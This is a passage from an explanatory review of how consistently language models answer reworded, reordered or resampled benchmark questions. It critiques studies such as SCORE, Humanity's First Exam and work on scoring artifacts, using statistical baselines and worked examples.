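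Consistency matters in its own right when people test a system with one wording and deploy it with others, when several people ask the same question and compare the answers, or when the same job runs every day. If a model always fails on the same one job in ten, the company finds this out during testing and gives that job to someone else. A model with the same accuracy that fails on every job one day in ten needs permanent supervision.

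Some developers already publish scores that require repeated success. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). AA-AnalystAgent tests models on real spreadsheets and reports. The model's single-attempt accuracy could be as low as 62.5%, if it failed the other questions every time, or as high as 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once. So an all-attempts score can't replace ordinary accuracy either.

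### How SCORE tests a model

SCORE stands for Systematic Consistency and Robustness Evaluation. Nalbandyan and colleagues chose three datasets with objectively checkable answers: MMLU-Pro; 2,340 multiple-choice questions from AGIEval, a collection of standardized exams such as the SAT and the LSAT; and 5,000 competition problems from MATH, with open-ended answers and five levels of difficulty. They ran nine open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), the older Llama 3 70B, Mistral Nemo 12B, Mistral Large 123B, Qwen-2 7B and 72B, and Yi-1.5 34B. None of the prompts contained solved examples.

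The first test puts each question into ten ordinary prompts that weren't designed to help or hurt the models. The prompts differ in wording and in where they place the question. The second test applies only to the multiple-choice datasets. It keeps the prompt fixed and reorders the options so that the correct answer is always A in one run, always B in the next, and so on, for ten runs on MMLU-Pro and four on AGIEval. A model that prefers certain letters will do well in some runs and badly in others. Mistral Nemo's accuracy on AGIEval, for example, went from 35.9% to 65.1% depending on which letter was correct.

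The third test leaves the prompt unchanged. The model answers it five times with different random seeds at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that lets it sometimes pick a less likely next word.

For each test, Nalbandyan and colleagues report the mean, lowest, and highest accuracy, along with a consistency rate, which is the pairwise answer consistency defined earlier. On MATH, a program checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, so 1/2 matches 0.5. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so a question with nine matching answers and one different answer scores 36 out of 45, or 80%.

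Their plots show each model as a vertical spread of accuracies instead of a single point. The option-order plot also shows the consistency rate.

One of the ten prompts, which told the model to reply with only a single letter, lowered accuracy on both multiple-choice datasets far more than the others did, probably because it stops the model from writing a chain of thought. Nalbandyan and colleagues call the effect curious and leave the prompt out of their further analysis. With this prompt included, Mistral Large's accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranges from 49.9% to 68.5%. Without it, the lowest score is 59.2%, so this one prompt accounts for half of the range. Differences in whether the model writes a chain of thought may also explain some of the remaining spread, since only four of the ten MMLU-Pro prompts contain the phrase "think step by step".

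### What the averages hide

Even without the single-letter prompt, a model's accuracy varied across prompts by as much as 15.2 points on MMLU-Pro, 10.6 on AGIEval and 7.9 on MATH. This range had little to do with how accurate the model was overall. On MATH, mean accuracy rose from 40.7% for Mistral Nemo to 70.9% for Mistral Large, while the range only narrowed from 3.2 points to 2.3.

But over the same step, consistency rose from 36.9% to 69.7%. The two Mistral models look about equally robust by accuracy range but very different by consistency. One reason is that the accuracy range doesn't change when a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

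Repeated runs with the same prompts give the clearest example of average accuracy hiding unstable answers. Over five seeds, Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro stayed between 72.6% and 72.9%, but it gave the same answer all five times on only 73.4% of the questions. The wording of the prompts did not change, so prompt sensitivity cannot explain this inconsistency. On MATH, changing the seed made most models about as inconsistent as changing the prompt did. Yi-1.5's consistency was 48.0% in both tests, and Mistral Large's was 69.7% across prompts and 68.6% across seeds.

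Nalbandyan and colleagues compare Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3 70B to show that robustness is separate from accuracy. Across prompts on MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 had a mean accuracy of 65.7% and Llama 3 had 59.1%, but their consistency was nearly the same, at 72.0% and 70.8% (these values are from the results table; the running text swaps them). On a ten-option test, the floor for answer consistency is about 45% at Llama 3.1's accuracy and 37% at Llama 3's. Llama 3's consistency is therefore 54% of the way from its floor to 100%, and Llama 3.1's is 50%, so the less accurate model is slightly more consistent after correcting for accuracy.

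Models with almost equal accuracy give a more direct comparison, since no correction is necessary. The SCORE results contain several such pairs:

| Test | Model | Mean accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval, ten prompts | Llama 3 70B | 69.2% | 80.5% |
| AGIEval, ten prompts | Mistral Large 123B | 68.8% | 74.3% |
| AGIEval, option order | Mistral Large 123B | 68.2% | 78.0% |
| AGIEval, option order | Yi-1.5 34B | 68.1% | 71.8% |
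| MMLU-Pro, five seeds | Qwen-2 7B | 44.6% | 92.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, five seeds | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% | 54.4% |

The gap of 38 points in the last pair is weaker evidence for a separate score than it looks, because Qwen-2 7B is an odd case. The share of answer pairs that agree on the correct option can't exceed the model's accuracy, so Qwen gave the same wrong answer twice in roughly 48% of all pairs. Qwen was also consistent only when the prompt stayed the same. Across ten prompts, its consistency on MMLU-Pro was 49.1%, hardly better than Llama 3.1 8B's 47.9%, so the seed test would have been a poor basis for choosing a model for robustness to wording.

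These pairs are also exceptions. Nalbandyan and colleagues describe accuracy and consistency as correlated but warn that higher accuracy doesn't always bring higher consistency. In their figures for the nine models on MMLU-Pro, the correlation is 0.98 across prompts and 0.93 across option orders. Across seeds it is 0.56, or 0.91 without Qwen-2 7B. Nine models is a small sample, and the floor alone would produce much of this correlation, so it doesn't prove that accuracy causes robustness, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use their regression to suggest. Still, a model's accuracy alone would have been enough to predict its consistency across prompts to within a few points.

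Answers also become less consistent as questions get harder. On the easiest level of MATH, 85% of answers were identical across seeds, compared with only 29.6% on the hardest. But consistency doesn't always follow accuracy. Llama 3.1 405B is about equally accurate on MMLU-Pro's physics and "other" subject groups, but not equally consistent on them.

### Humanity's First Exam

The most accurate model in SCORE still got more than a quarter of MMLU-Pro questions wrong. If instability comes mainly from difficulty, it should nearly disappear when strong models answer easy questions. Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested 18 recent models on such questions, including how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

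Humanity's First Exam contains 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes a family as one seed question and three relatives that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic. Some relatives therefore have different answers, like the baker's problem with new numbers, so they are not variants in the strict sense. A model can also fail a relative just because its picture is harder to make out.

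Each model answered each prompt six times, without web search or code. Kelly and colleagues report three main scores. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single attempt. Family pass@4 gives the model four attempts at each prompt and counts success at least once. Family pass⁴, with an exponent, is much stricter, because the model must get all four prompts right on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers out of 16. Let $p_{fv}$ be the chance that a model gets prompt $v$ of family $f$ right on one attempt, and $F$ the number of families. Then

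$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{4F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\sum_{v=1}^{4}p_{fv},\qquad \text{family pass}^4=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\prod_{v=1}^{4}p_{fv}^{\,4}.$$

Faisal describes family pass@4 as solving a family at least once. This could mean one success on each of the four prompts or one success anywhere among the 16 answers, and only the first would show that a model can solve every prompt.

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. They averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. They conclude that high single-attempt accuracy hides substantial unreliability.

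### How much of the gap accuracy predicts

A model that is right 97% of the time will not be right 16 times in a row 97% of the time, even if every prompt is equally easy and wording has no effect on it. The drop from pass@1 to family pass⁴ therefore needs a baseline. The simplest is the one that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues drew for strict consistency, with equally hard items and independent errors:

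| Accuracy on one attempt | Four correct out of four | Sixteen correct out of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 97% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 98% | 92.2% | 72.4% |

Family pass⁴ requires 16 correct answers, and the matching baseline is about 61%. The leading models score 85.8%, some 24 points higher, so their accuracy more than accounts for their shortfall. The 88.5% baseline is for four attempts at a single prompt, and comparing the leaders' score with it would wrongly attribute a small part of the shortfall to unreliability.

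The leaders beat the baseline because their errors cluster. At 97% accuracy, the 16 answers in a family contain 0.48 errors on average. If only 14.2% of families contain any error, those families must have about 3.4 errors each. The leaders get most families entirely right, and in roughly one family in seven they fail about a fifth of the time. Kelly and colleagues can fairly say that pass@1 hides this. A model with 97% accuracy could score anything from 52% to 97% on family pass⁴, depending on how its errors are spread, so the strict score adds information. Here it shows that the models are steadier than their accuracy alone would suggest.

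Near the top of the scale, small differences in accuracy can produce large differences in family pass⁴, even when errors are independent. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra are at most about two points apart on single attempts but 12 points apart on family pass⁴, so they look like the case that concerns holders of this view, two models with similar accuracy and very different reliability. But independent errors would produce an even larger gap of 18 points between a model at 96% accuracy, which would score 52%, and one at Astra's 97.8%, which would score 70%, because the score would be accuracy raised to the sixteenth power. At 90% accuracy, independent errors would give 18.5%, almost exactly the weakest model's score.

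The sample is also small. Rojas notes that the confidence intervals come from resampling whole families, which is right because answers within a family are related. With 136 families, the margin of error on a score of 85.8% could be as much as six points.

The exam's failure rates also do not estimate how often models fail on simple questions in general, because the questions were selected for causing failures. Kelly and colleagues accepted a seed only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if the failure looked absurd for a strong model. This is a sensible way to collect informative questions, but some seeds probably got in through bad luck. If all five models had a 97% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, at least one of the 20 attempts would still fail 46% of the time.

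People also make mistakes on these questions. At least three of four human raters answered every seed correctly, but according to Faisal their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, below that of the leading models. A person with that accuracy whose errors were independent would get 16 out of 16 on only 21% of families. Human errors surely cluster too, so the true figure would be higher. Still, 100% is not an obvious standard for human performance on this test.

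Finally, most of the remaining errors have little to do with wording or reasoning. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Extra reasoning time helped far less with these than with text and symbolic tasks. A model that miscounts the mugs on one attempt in five is unreliable, but the fix is probably better vision, and its score on this exam is weak evidence about how it would handle a reworded mathematics problem.

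## The view that robustness follows from accuracy

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that once a model has mastered a task, it answers consistently however the task is presented. They would therefore expect strong models to be steady on most of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. On this view, robustness depends mostly on the combination of model and task, so it makes little sense to call a model robust or fragile in general. The same model can be steady when it judges film reviews and erratic when it answers graduate-level physics questions.

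They think earlier researchers missed this because they tested robustness mainly on difficult tasks, where models are unsure of many answers. If they are right, researchers can put less effort into measuring robustness, because it "is likely to improve alongside performance". Companies could also already trust models on older tasks that benchmark builders dropped because nearly every model does well on them.

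### Nine models, six datasets, 24 configurations

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets. The models included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, three Llama models and Mistral Large 3. The easiest datasets were IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. The others were MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and RewardBench, a test of how well a model judges other models' responses.

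Each model was tested on every item in 24 configurations, covering every combination of two paraphrased templates, two or four solved examples, two temperatures (0.2 and 0.6) and three levels of noise. The noise levels were no noise, every space replaced with a different character such as a tab, and a random string of 70 characters added at the beginning and end. Models were prompted to give only the final answer, without a chain of thought. Robustness was strict answer consistency across all 24 configurations, and accuracy was the average over the same configurations.

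Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, the fitted line has a slope of 1.05, so a pair with ten points more accuracy tends to have 10.5 points more consistency. Accuracy explains 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, where the models were almost equally accurate, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. Two measures based on scores instead of answers gave similar trends.

The floor on pairwise consistency doesn't explain this line. With 24 configurations, a model can be almost 96% accurate and still get every item wrong at least once. Strict consistency could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100% on five of the six datasets, so its regular rise with accuracy is an empirical finding. But part of the link is nearly true by definition, because an item that a model gets right in all 24 configurations counts fully towards both scores, and such items make up most of an easy dataset.

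### A baseline that is easy to beat

The random baseline described earlier is about 38% for a model with 96% accuracy ($0.96^{24}$) and 0.5% for one with 80% ($0.80^{24}$). The models beat this baseline by an average of 43.4 points on IMDB and 62.9 on BoolQ. On the other four datasets, the baseline is practically zero. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that accurate models are much more consistent than a high success rate alone would make them.

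The baseline assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every item. Suppose instead that a model always gets 85% of the yes-or-no questions in a dataset right, always gets 5% wrong, and guesses at random on the remaining 10%. Its accuracy is 85% plus half of 10%, or 90%. Almost none of the guessed items will be right all 24 times or wrong all 24 times, so its strict correctness consistency is also about 90%. The baseline for this accuracy is $0.90^{24}$, or 8%.

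This model beats the baseline by 82 points, although it answers at random whenever it is unsure. The largest margin that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mention is 70.4 points, for Llama 4 Scout on BoolQ. Differences in difficulty between items alone can produce margins this large, so beating the baseline doesn't show that a model is unaffected by the wording. A better comparison is with 24 repeats of the same prompt, which would preserve each item's difficulty for that model.

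Repeats would also account for sampling noise, which at either temperature can change an answer between configurations even if the prompt change has no effect. For example, an item that a model gets right 98% of the time in any wording still has a 38% chance of at least one error in 24 responses. Sampling noise most often flips answers to items on which a model is unsure, and hard datasets contain more of these items. Accuracy and consistency would therefore rise together even if wording had no effect.

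Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested whether the choice of configuration affected accuracy, using analysis of variance, which splits the variation in scores between several factors. Only seven of the 24 tests were significant, all for the noise or the number of solved examples, and the largest effect accounted for about 0.5% of the variance. They conclude that the changes act as arbitrary noise and that no single type of change accounts for the results.

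But these tests measure only average accuracy, which can stay the same while success rates on individual questions change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this when they put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of each question and compared 20 responses with the extra text to 20 without it. Their instability score is the average absolute change in a question's success rate, minus the change expected from sampling noise alone. With the extra text, GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro stayed at 78.0%, but its instability was 4.3 points.

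Zhang and colleagues' results also partly support Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. The success rate tended to change more on questions where a model had been unsure without the added text. The correlation was modest, at 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues used separate responses to measure uncertainty and change. Small disturbances probably affect a model less when it strongly favours one answer, which would make mastery a cause of robustness, but the correlation is weak enough that other causes could also have a large effect.

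### Easy tasks or good models

The fitted line combines comparisons between datasets with comparisons between models on the same dataset. Someone choosing a model for a particular job needs the comparison between models.

The published accuracies show how much each comparison contributes. About 87.4% of the variance in accuracy over the 54 pairs lies between the datasets and only 12.6% between models on the same dataset. Write $b$ for the first share and $r_w$ for the correlation between accuracy and consistency within datasets, calculated after subtracting each dataset's averages. The share of variance that the pooled line explains then has an upper limit:

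$$R^2\le b+(1-b)\,r_w^2 .$$

The line explains a reported 92.4% of the variance, which requires $r_w$ to be at least 0.63. For the six datasets taken together, this rules out a reversal like the one in the earlier invented example, so on the whole the more accurate models were more consistent on the same questions. Most of the fit could still come from differences between datasets, because the line could explain up to 87.4% of the variance even if accuracy and consistency were unrelated within datasets and $r_w$ were zero.

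Most of the evidence that accuracy predicts consistency comes from the harder datasets. MMLU-Pro and GPQA account for 86% of the variance in accuracy within datasets. On GPQA, the two gpt-oss models scored 66% and 68%, and no other model scored more than 46%. These two are the only models tested that normally reason before they answer, and reasoning may raise both accuracy and consistency. On IMDB and BoolQ, the models are so close in accuracy that the two datasets contribute only 2% of the variance within datasets. The data can't establish that small differences in accuracy predict consistency on the saturated tasks, where Ashury-Tahan and colleagues most want to rely on accuracy.

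They also conclude that robustness depends mainly on competence at the task and only weakly on the model. This conclusion depends on their choice of datasets and models. They picked datasets of very different difficulty and nine fairly capable models, so the datasets were bound to explain more of the variation. A mix of very weak and very strong models on datasets of similar difficulty would make the model look more important. In the SCORE results for MMLU-Pro, where all the variation was between models, accuracy also predicted consistency across prompts very well.

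### Models that leave the line

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues themselves report some exceptions. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were about one point apart in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%, respectively. With 100 items per model, that 22-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On MMLU, the same two models differed by six points in accuracy and by 40% in consistency. Llama 4 Scout was less accurate on BoolQ than gpt-oss-20b (88% against 94%) but more consistent (about 75% against 56%).

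gpt-oss-20b is less consistent than gpt-oss-120b on two datasets, which suggests that a model can have a general tendency to be inconsistent. But the strict measure may exaggerate this tendency. Both models were about 94% accurate on BoolQ, so each gave roughly 144 wrong answers in 2,400 responses. If these errors were spread evenly over only the items each model answered inconsistently, gpt-oss-120b made six or seven errors on each of 22 items, and gpt-oss-20b made about three on each of 44. Their pairwise consistency would be about 91% and 89%. A user who compares the answers to two random wordings would hardly notice this difference, but a user who needs the same answer to all 24 wordings would notice it. Some of gpt-oss-20b's errors may also be answers in an unexpected format, because the scorer accepted only exact matches.

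Zhang and colleagues found larger differences at equal accuracy, with a measure that allows for sampling noise:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without added text | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | 1.2 points |
| GPQA | GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | 4.9 points |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 6.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | 2.4 points |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 4.6 points |
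| MMLU-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | 5.9 points |

The GPT models in this table ran without reasoning and the other two ran with the lowest reasoning setting, so comparing gpt-oss-120b with the GPT models isn't entirely fair. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had the same setting, and GPT-5.4 was nearly twice as unstable on MMLU-Pro. Across all eight models in the study, accuracy and instability on MMLU-Pro correlate at only about −0.3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the correlation is slightly positive, at about 0.15, so the more accurate models were, if anything, less stable.

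The models also changed their answers on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00. If irrelevant text affected certain questions for every model, the changes should have been correlated. This fits the idea that robustness depends on a pairing, though the pairing is between a model and an individual question. The dataset's overall difficulty won't identify which answers will change.

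### The table-reasoning results

As further evidence, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalyse ToRR, the benchmark of questions about tables. In the original study, *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran 14 models on ten datasets. They presented each table in 35 ways, using seven text formats, such as JSON and HTML, each with the original table and four rearrangements, such as shuffled rows. The models always chose the most likely next word, so these results have none of the sampling noise from temperature that complicates the newer experiment.

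The reanalysis gives a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness "at the dataset level". The figure probably compares models, each averaged over all ten datasets, although the wording suggests a comparison of easy and hard datasets. The 14 models' overall scores in *The Mighty ToRR* also correlate at 0.91. A correlation across models would support the claim that better models are more robust, but it would be little evidence about whether robustness comes from the task.

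The correlation between performance and robustness varies widely by dataset. Across the 14 models, it is about 0.98 on the Wikipedia table questions and −0.11 on the financial ones. Llama 3.1 8B, the consistent but nearly always wrong model mentioned earlier, partly explains the negative figure. Other models fit the expected pattern, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which were both 43% accurate on the financial questions and had robustness scores of 56% and 57%.

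The two papers share a first author and several others but draw different conclusions. In 2025 the researchers concluded that even strong models were brittle on tables. The newer paper attributes such brittleness to tasks that models haven't mastered, and ToRR fits this explanation because no model's overall performance exceeded 0.50. But on the Wikipedia questions, most models scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and robustness was still only around 0.75, meaning that a typical model's best and worst scores on the same question differed by about 0.25 on average.

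*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports a similar relation on a much larger scale. For 12,000 instructions with 11 variants each, performance varies less where its average is higher, and a linear fit between average performance and its standard deviation across variants has an $R^2$ of 0.70. Part of this relation is again arithmetic, since scores near the maximum have little room to vary. Contrary to Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, the paper recommends that evaluators report prompt sensitivity explicitly, as a basic dimension of a model's capability. The choice between these recommendations depends on whether the remaining differences in sensitivity are large enough to affect someone's choice of model, which a strong correlation doesn't establish.

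### Relying on saturated tasks

The evidence is mostly encouraging for a company that wants to use a model on an easy, well-tested task. On IMDB, the models gave the same label in all 24 configurations for about 87% of the reviews on average. Overall accuracy reached 97%, so at least 74% of the responses must have been right even on the reviews where the label changed. The errors are therefore concentrated in a small group of reviews, and a company could find many of these errors by running each review several times.

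But about 13 reviews in 100 changed label at least once, and this number ranged from 6 to 19 across models. The models' accuracy differed by only two points, too little to indicate such a range. High accuracy is a good reason to expect fair consistency on a task, but a company that needs a particular level of consistency still has to measure it.

A model can also be consistently wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined 15 older benchmarks on which evaluators commonly blamed the remaining errors on faulty questions. They removed ambiguous questions, corrected wrong reference answers, and retested the leading models of January 2025. Faulty questions accounted for more than half of the failures on most of the benchmarks, but on most tasks no model got every remaining question right. When asked which of two events happened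 second, several models named the first one over 85% of the time.

Rewording such a question might never reveal the fault, because the model could give the same wrong answer to every version. Faulty questions also distort the comparison between robustness and accuracy. A model that answers a mislabelled item correctly in all 24 configurations is perfectly consistent, but the scorer marks it wrong every time. On a saturated benchmark, where a few mislabelled items can make up a large share of the apparent errors, this makes models look less competent without making them look less robust.

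Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusions to mild changes that preserve the meaning of a prompt. They tested no closed models in their main experiment and warn that the relation may not hold for deliberate attacks, changes that alter the meaning, or models that use tools. The last exception covers the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, whose reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. The agents' reliability score also counts whether they take similar steps, use similar resources and correctly judge their chances of success, so this result doesn't directly contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' findings. An agent that reaches the right result every time has mastered the task in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' sense, but it can still score poorly on reliability because it takes a different route on each attempt.

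## The view that scoring methods create much of the apparent fragility

If a scorer can parse one answer format but not another, a consistent model will look fragile. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the published evidence of prompt sensitivity arises this way. They also consider extreme sensitivity implausible because developers train chat models on instructions in many formats.

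If they are right, a robustness score partly measures the evaluator's own software, and so does any line that relates robustness to accuracy.

### How a scorer marks a correct answer wrong

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, describe their scorer for multiple-choice questions in enough detail to follow a response through it:

1. Remove spaces, punctuation and bullet marks from the start of the response. If the first character is a valid option letter, take it as the answer.
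2. Otherwise, go through the lines from last to first, looking for an option letter on its own.
3. If there is none, take the first character as the answer, whatever it is.

Suppose a question asks which energy source is renewable, and the options are (A) coal, (B) oil, (C) wind and (D) natural gas. The model writes "Let's compare the options. Coal, oil and natural gas take millions of years to form, but wind doesn't run out." On a new line it adds "The correct answer is C." The first character is L, which isn't an option, and the second step finds nothing either because the last line is a sentence. The scorer returns L and marks the response wrong. If the prompt had asked for only a letter, the model would have written "C" and been marked correct.

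The same rule can also mark a wrong answer as correct. A response that starts with "Coal is a fossil fuel" counts as C, even if the model goes on to choose natural gas.

Karmakar and Chatterjee saw the effect on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions, using five prompts. The models' average accuracy over the four prompts that led to direct answers ranged from 70.5% to 89.7%. The fifth prompt told the models to think step by step and give the letter on the last line, and scores fell by 72–88%, to between 9.8% and 19.8%. All five scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, although the paper's text says four of the five are.

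The researchers then repaired the scoring of the same responses in two ways. Searching for phrases such as "the correct answer is", followed by a letter, recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy. The other repair added "Final answer:" to each response and made the model continue with A, B, C or D. This recovered 102.7%, so the models did slightly better with step-by-step reasoning than with the other prompts. The two percentages are averaged differently, and the mean of the five models' recoveries is 95.3% for the phrase search.

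The forced letter gives the model another chance to answer, so it does more than rescore the original response. It made the biggest difference for Qwen-2.5-7B, where it recovered 99.9% of the loss, compared with 76.4% for the phrase search. Some of Qwen's responses had got stuck repeating a letter or had reached the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the phrase search changes only the scorer and still recovers most of the loss, so the collapse is a measurement error. Because it comes from an unusually bad pairing of prompt and scorer, on one benchmark and five small models, it is weak evidence of how often published results contain errors this large.

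### Option probabilities, short limits and refusals

Some evaluators calculate how likely the model is to continue the prompt with each option and count the most likely one as its answer, instead of having the model write an answer. One of Hua and colleagues' templates asks the model to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. The most likely first word is then "I", so an evaluator who checks the option letters at that point compares very small probabilities, in a place where the model would not have written a letter.

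A common scoring rule for open-ended answers counts the words a response shares with the reference answer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference is "50 years". Responses can also lose marks because they hit a length limit before the answer, or because the scorer treats a refusal to answer as an error.

The effect on a robustness measure is easy to calculate. Suppose a model's true accuracy is $A$ in every variant, the scorer cannot read a share $f_j$ of the responses to variant $j$, and it gives these responses an average mark of $g$. If the unreadable responses are right as often as the others, the measured accuracy is

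$$\hat A_j=(1-f_j)A+f_j\,g,$$

and the difference between two variants is

$$\hat A_j-\hat A_k=(f_k-f_j)(A-g).$$

If the scorer fails on 2% of responses to one variant and 12% of responses to another, and counts those responses as wrong, a model with 80% accuracy appears to lose 8 points, while a model with 30% accuracy appears to lose only 3. The better model therefore looks more fragile, which could be mistaken for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The relative drop is about 10% for both models.

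Length limits may have affected another of Karmakar and Chatterjee's results. They left out the step-by-step prompt and measured the accuracy range over the other four prompts for ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. Larger models did not reliably have smaller ranges. On SST-2, where the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the Spearman correlation between parameter count and accuracy range was +0.26 (p = 0.47). This correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match. On the other four benchmarks it was between −0.24 and +0.47. None of these correlations was significant. With ten models, a correlation had to be above about 0.65 to be significant.

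One of the ten models, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had an accuracy range of 91.6 points on SST-2, so its worst score was at most 8.4%, while random guessing would give about 50%. The scorer probably couldn't find most of this model's answers, because responses to these prompts were limited to 32 tokens and models of this kind write out their reasoning first. Without this model, the correlation between parameter count and accuracy range falls to about 0.12. Parameter count is still a poor guide to the accuracy range in this sample, but some of the ranges may be wrong.

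### Rule-based scoring against a model as judge

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The templates for multiple-choice questions varied the instruction, the requested form of the answer and the labels of the options. To avoid sampling noise, the researchers always used each model's most likely next token.

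The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The rule-based method compared option probabilities on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, counted shared words on NarrativeQA, and extracted and simplified the final expression on MATH. In the other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and judged whether the response matched the reference. SimpleQA had no rule-based scorer, so it has only judge scores.

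The most extreme case is Google's Gemma-2 9B on ARC-Challenge. Under rule-based scoring, its accuracy ran from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the results table gives a mean accuracy of 0.9027 and a standard deviation of 0.0046. The paper's introduction rounds that standard deviation to 0.005 and gives a range of 0.17, but twelve values with a standard deviation of 0.0046 can have a range of at most $0.0046\sqrt{24}$, or about 0.023. The 0.17 is probably a misprint for 0.017. Gemma-2 therefore answered about 90% of the questions correctly with every template, including the one for which rule-based scoring gave 0.25, the level of guessing.

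The judge also made model rankings steadier. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the Spearman correlation over all pairs of templates:

| Benchmark | Rule-based scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
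| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

(For NarrativeQA, the running text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59.) The first two columns are the fair comparison. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they cover only the four open models because rule-based scoring was not available for the commercial ones. Adding the commercial models makes the rankings look steadier, partly because their scores are well separated from those of the open models (94–96% versus 83–90% on ARC-Challenge). The rankings of the four open models on GPQA Diamond still vary quite a lot between templates.

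Rule-based scoring can work as well as a judge when the rules are good enough. On MATH, where the scorer recognises equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly steady results. A judge also helped with older models, cutting the standard deviation across templates for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 14.1 points to 1.8. Some of the large effects reported in 2023 may therefore have come from scoring. Sclar and colleagues' 76-point gap was for a larger model of the same generation, but that result was not rescored here.

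On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the comparison changes both the scoring method and the output being scored. The rule-based method uses probabilities from a model that hasn't written anything, while the judge scores a written answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model answer in its own words. Applying a good text search to the same written answers would have separated the two effects, as Karmakar and Chatterjee's phrase search did for the step-by-step prompt.

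### Changes that human markers confirm

Hua and colleagues measure steadiness by the standard deviation of accuracy and by rankings, both of which depend only on averages. But they also had three students mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, with one model per benchmark. These marks show results on individual questions without any scoring software.

Gemma-2 answered 86% of ARC-Challenge questions either correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. The rate was only 52% on GPQA Diamond, and it was 68% for GPT-4.1-mini on MATH. Hua and colleagues call these rates high and conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but on GPQA Diamond, 24 of the 50 questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

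They also report Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, treating the templates as raters. One minus this kappa equals the prompt share of variance, corrected for the small number of variants. Kappa was between 0.67 and 0.79 on the six benchmarks, so the prompt share was between 21% and 33%. This is smaller than the share of about half that Romanou and colleagues found for most open models on other benchmarks, but it is not negligible. On MATH, part of the prompt share comes from the solved examples, which also changed between templates.

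These changes are compatible with Gemma-2's steady average on ARC-Challenge, because gains and losses on different questions cancel out.

### One-token answers and free-form answers

Restricting the form of the answer can also exaggerate the effect of added text. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of 900 questions from ARC-Easy, GSM8K and MMLU. The word was polite, random (such as "banana") or insulting, with three levels of insult. The main experiment limited seven models to generating one token, and a second let them answer freely.

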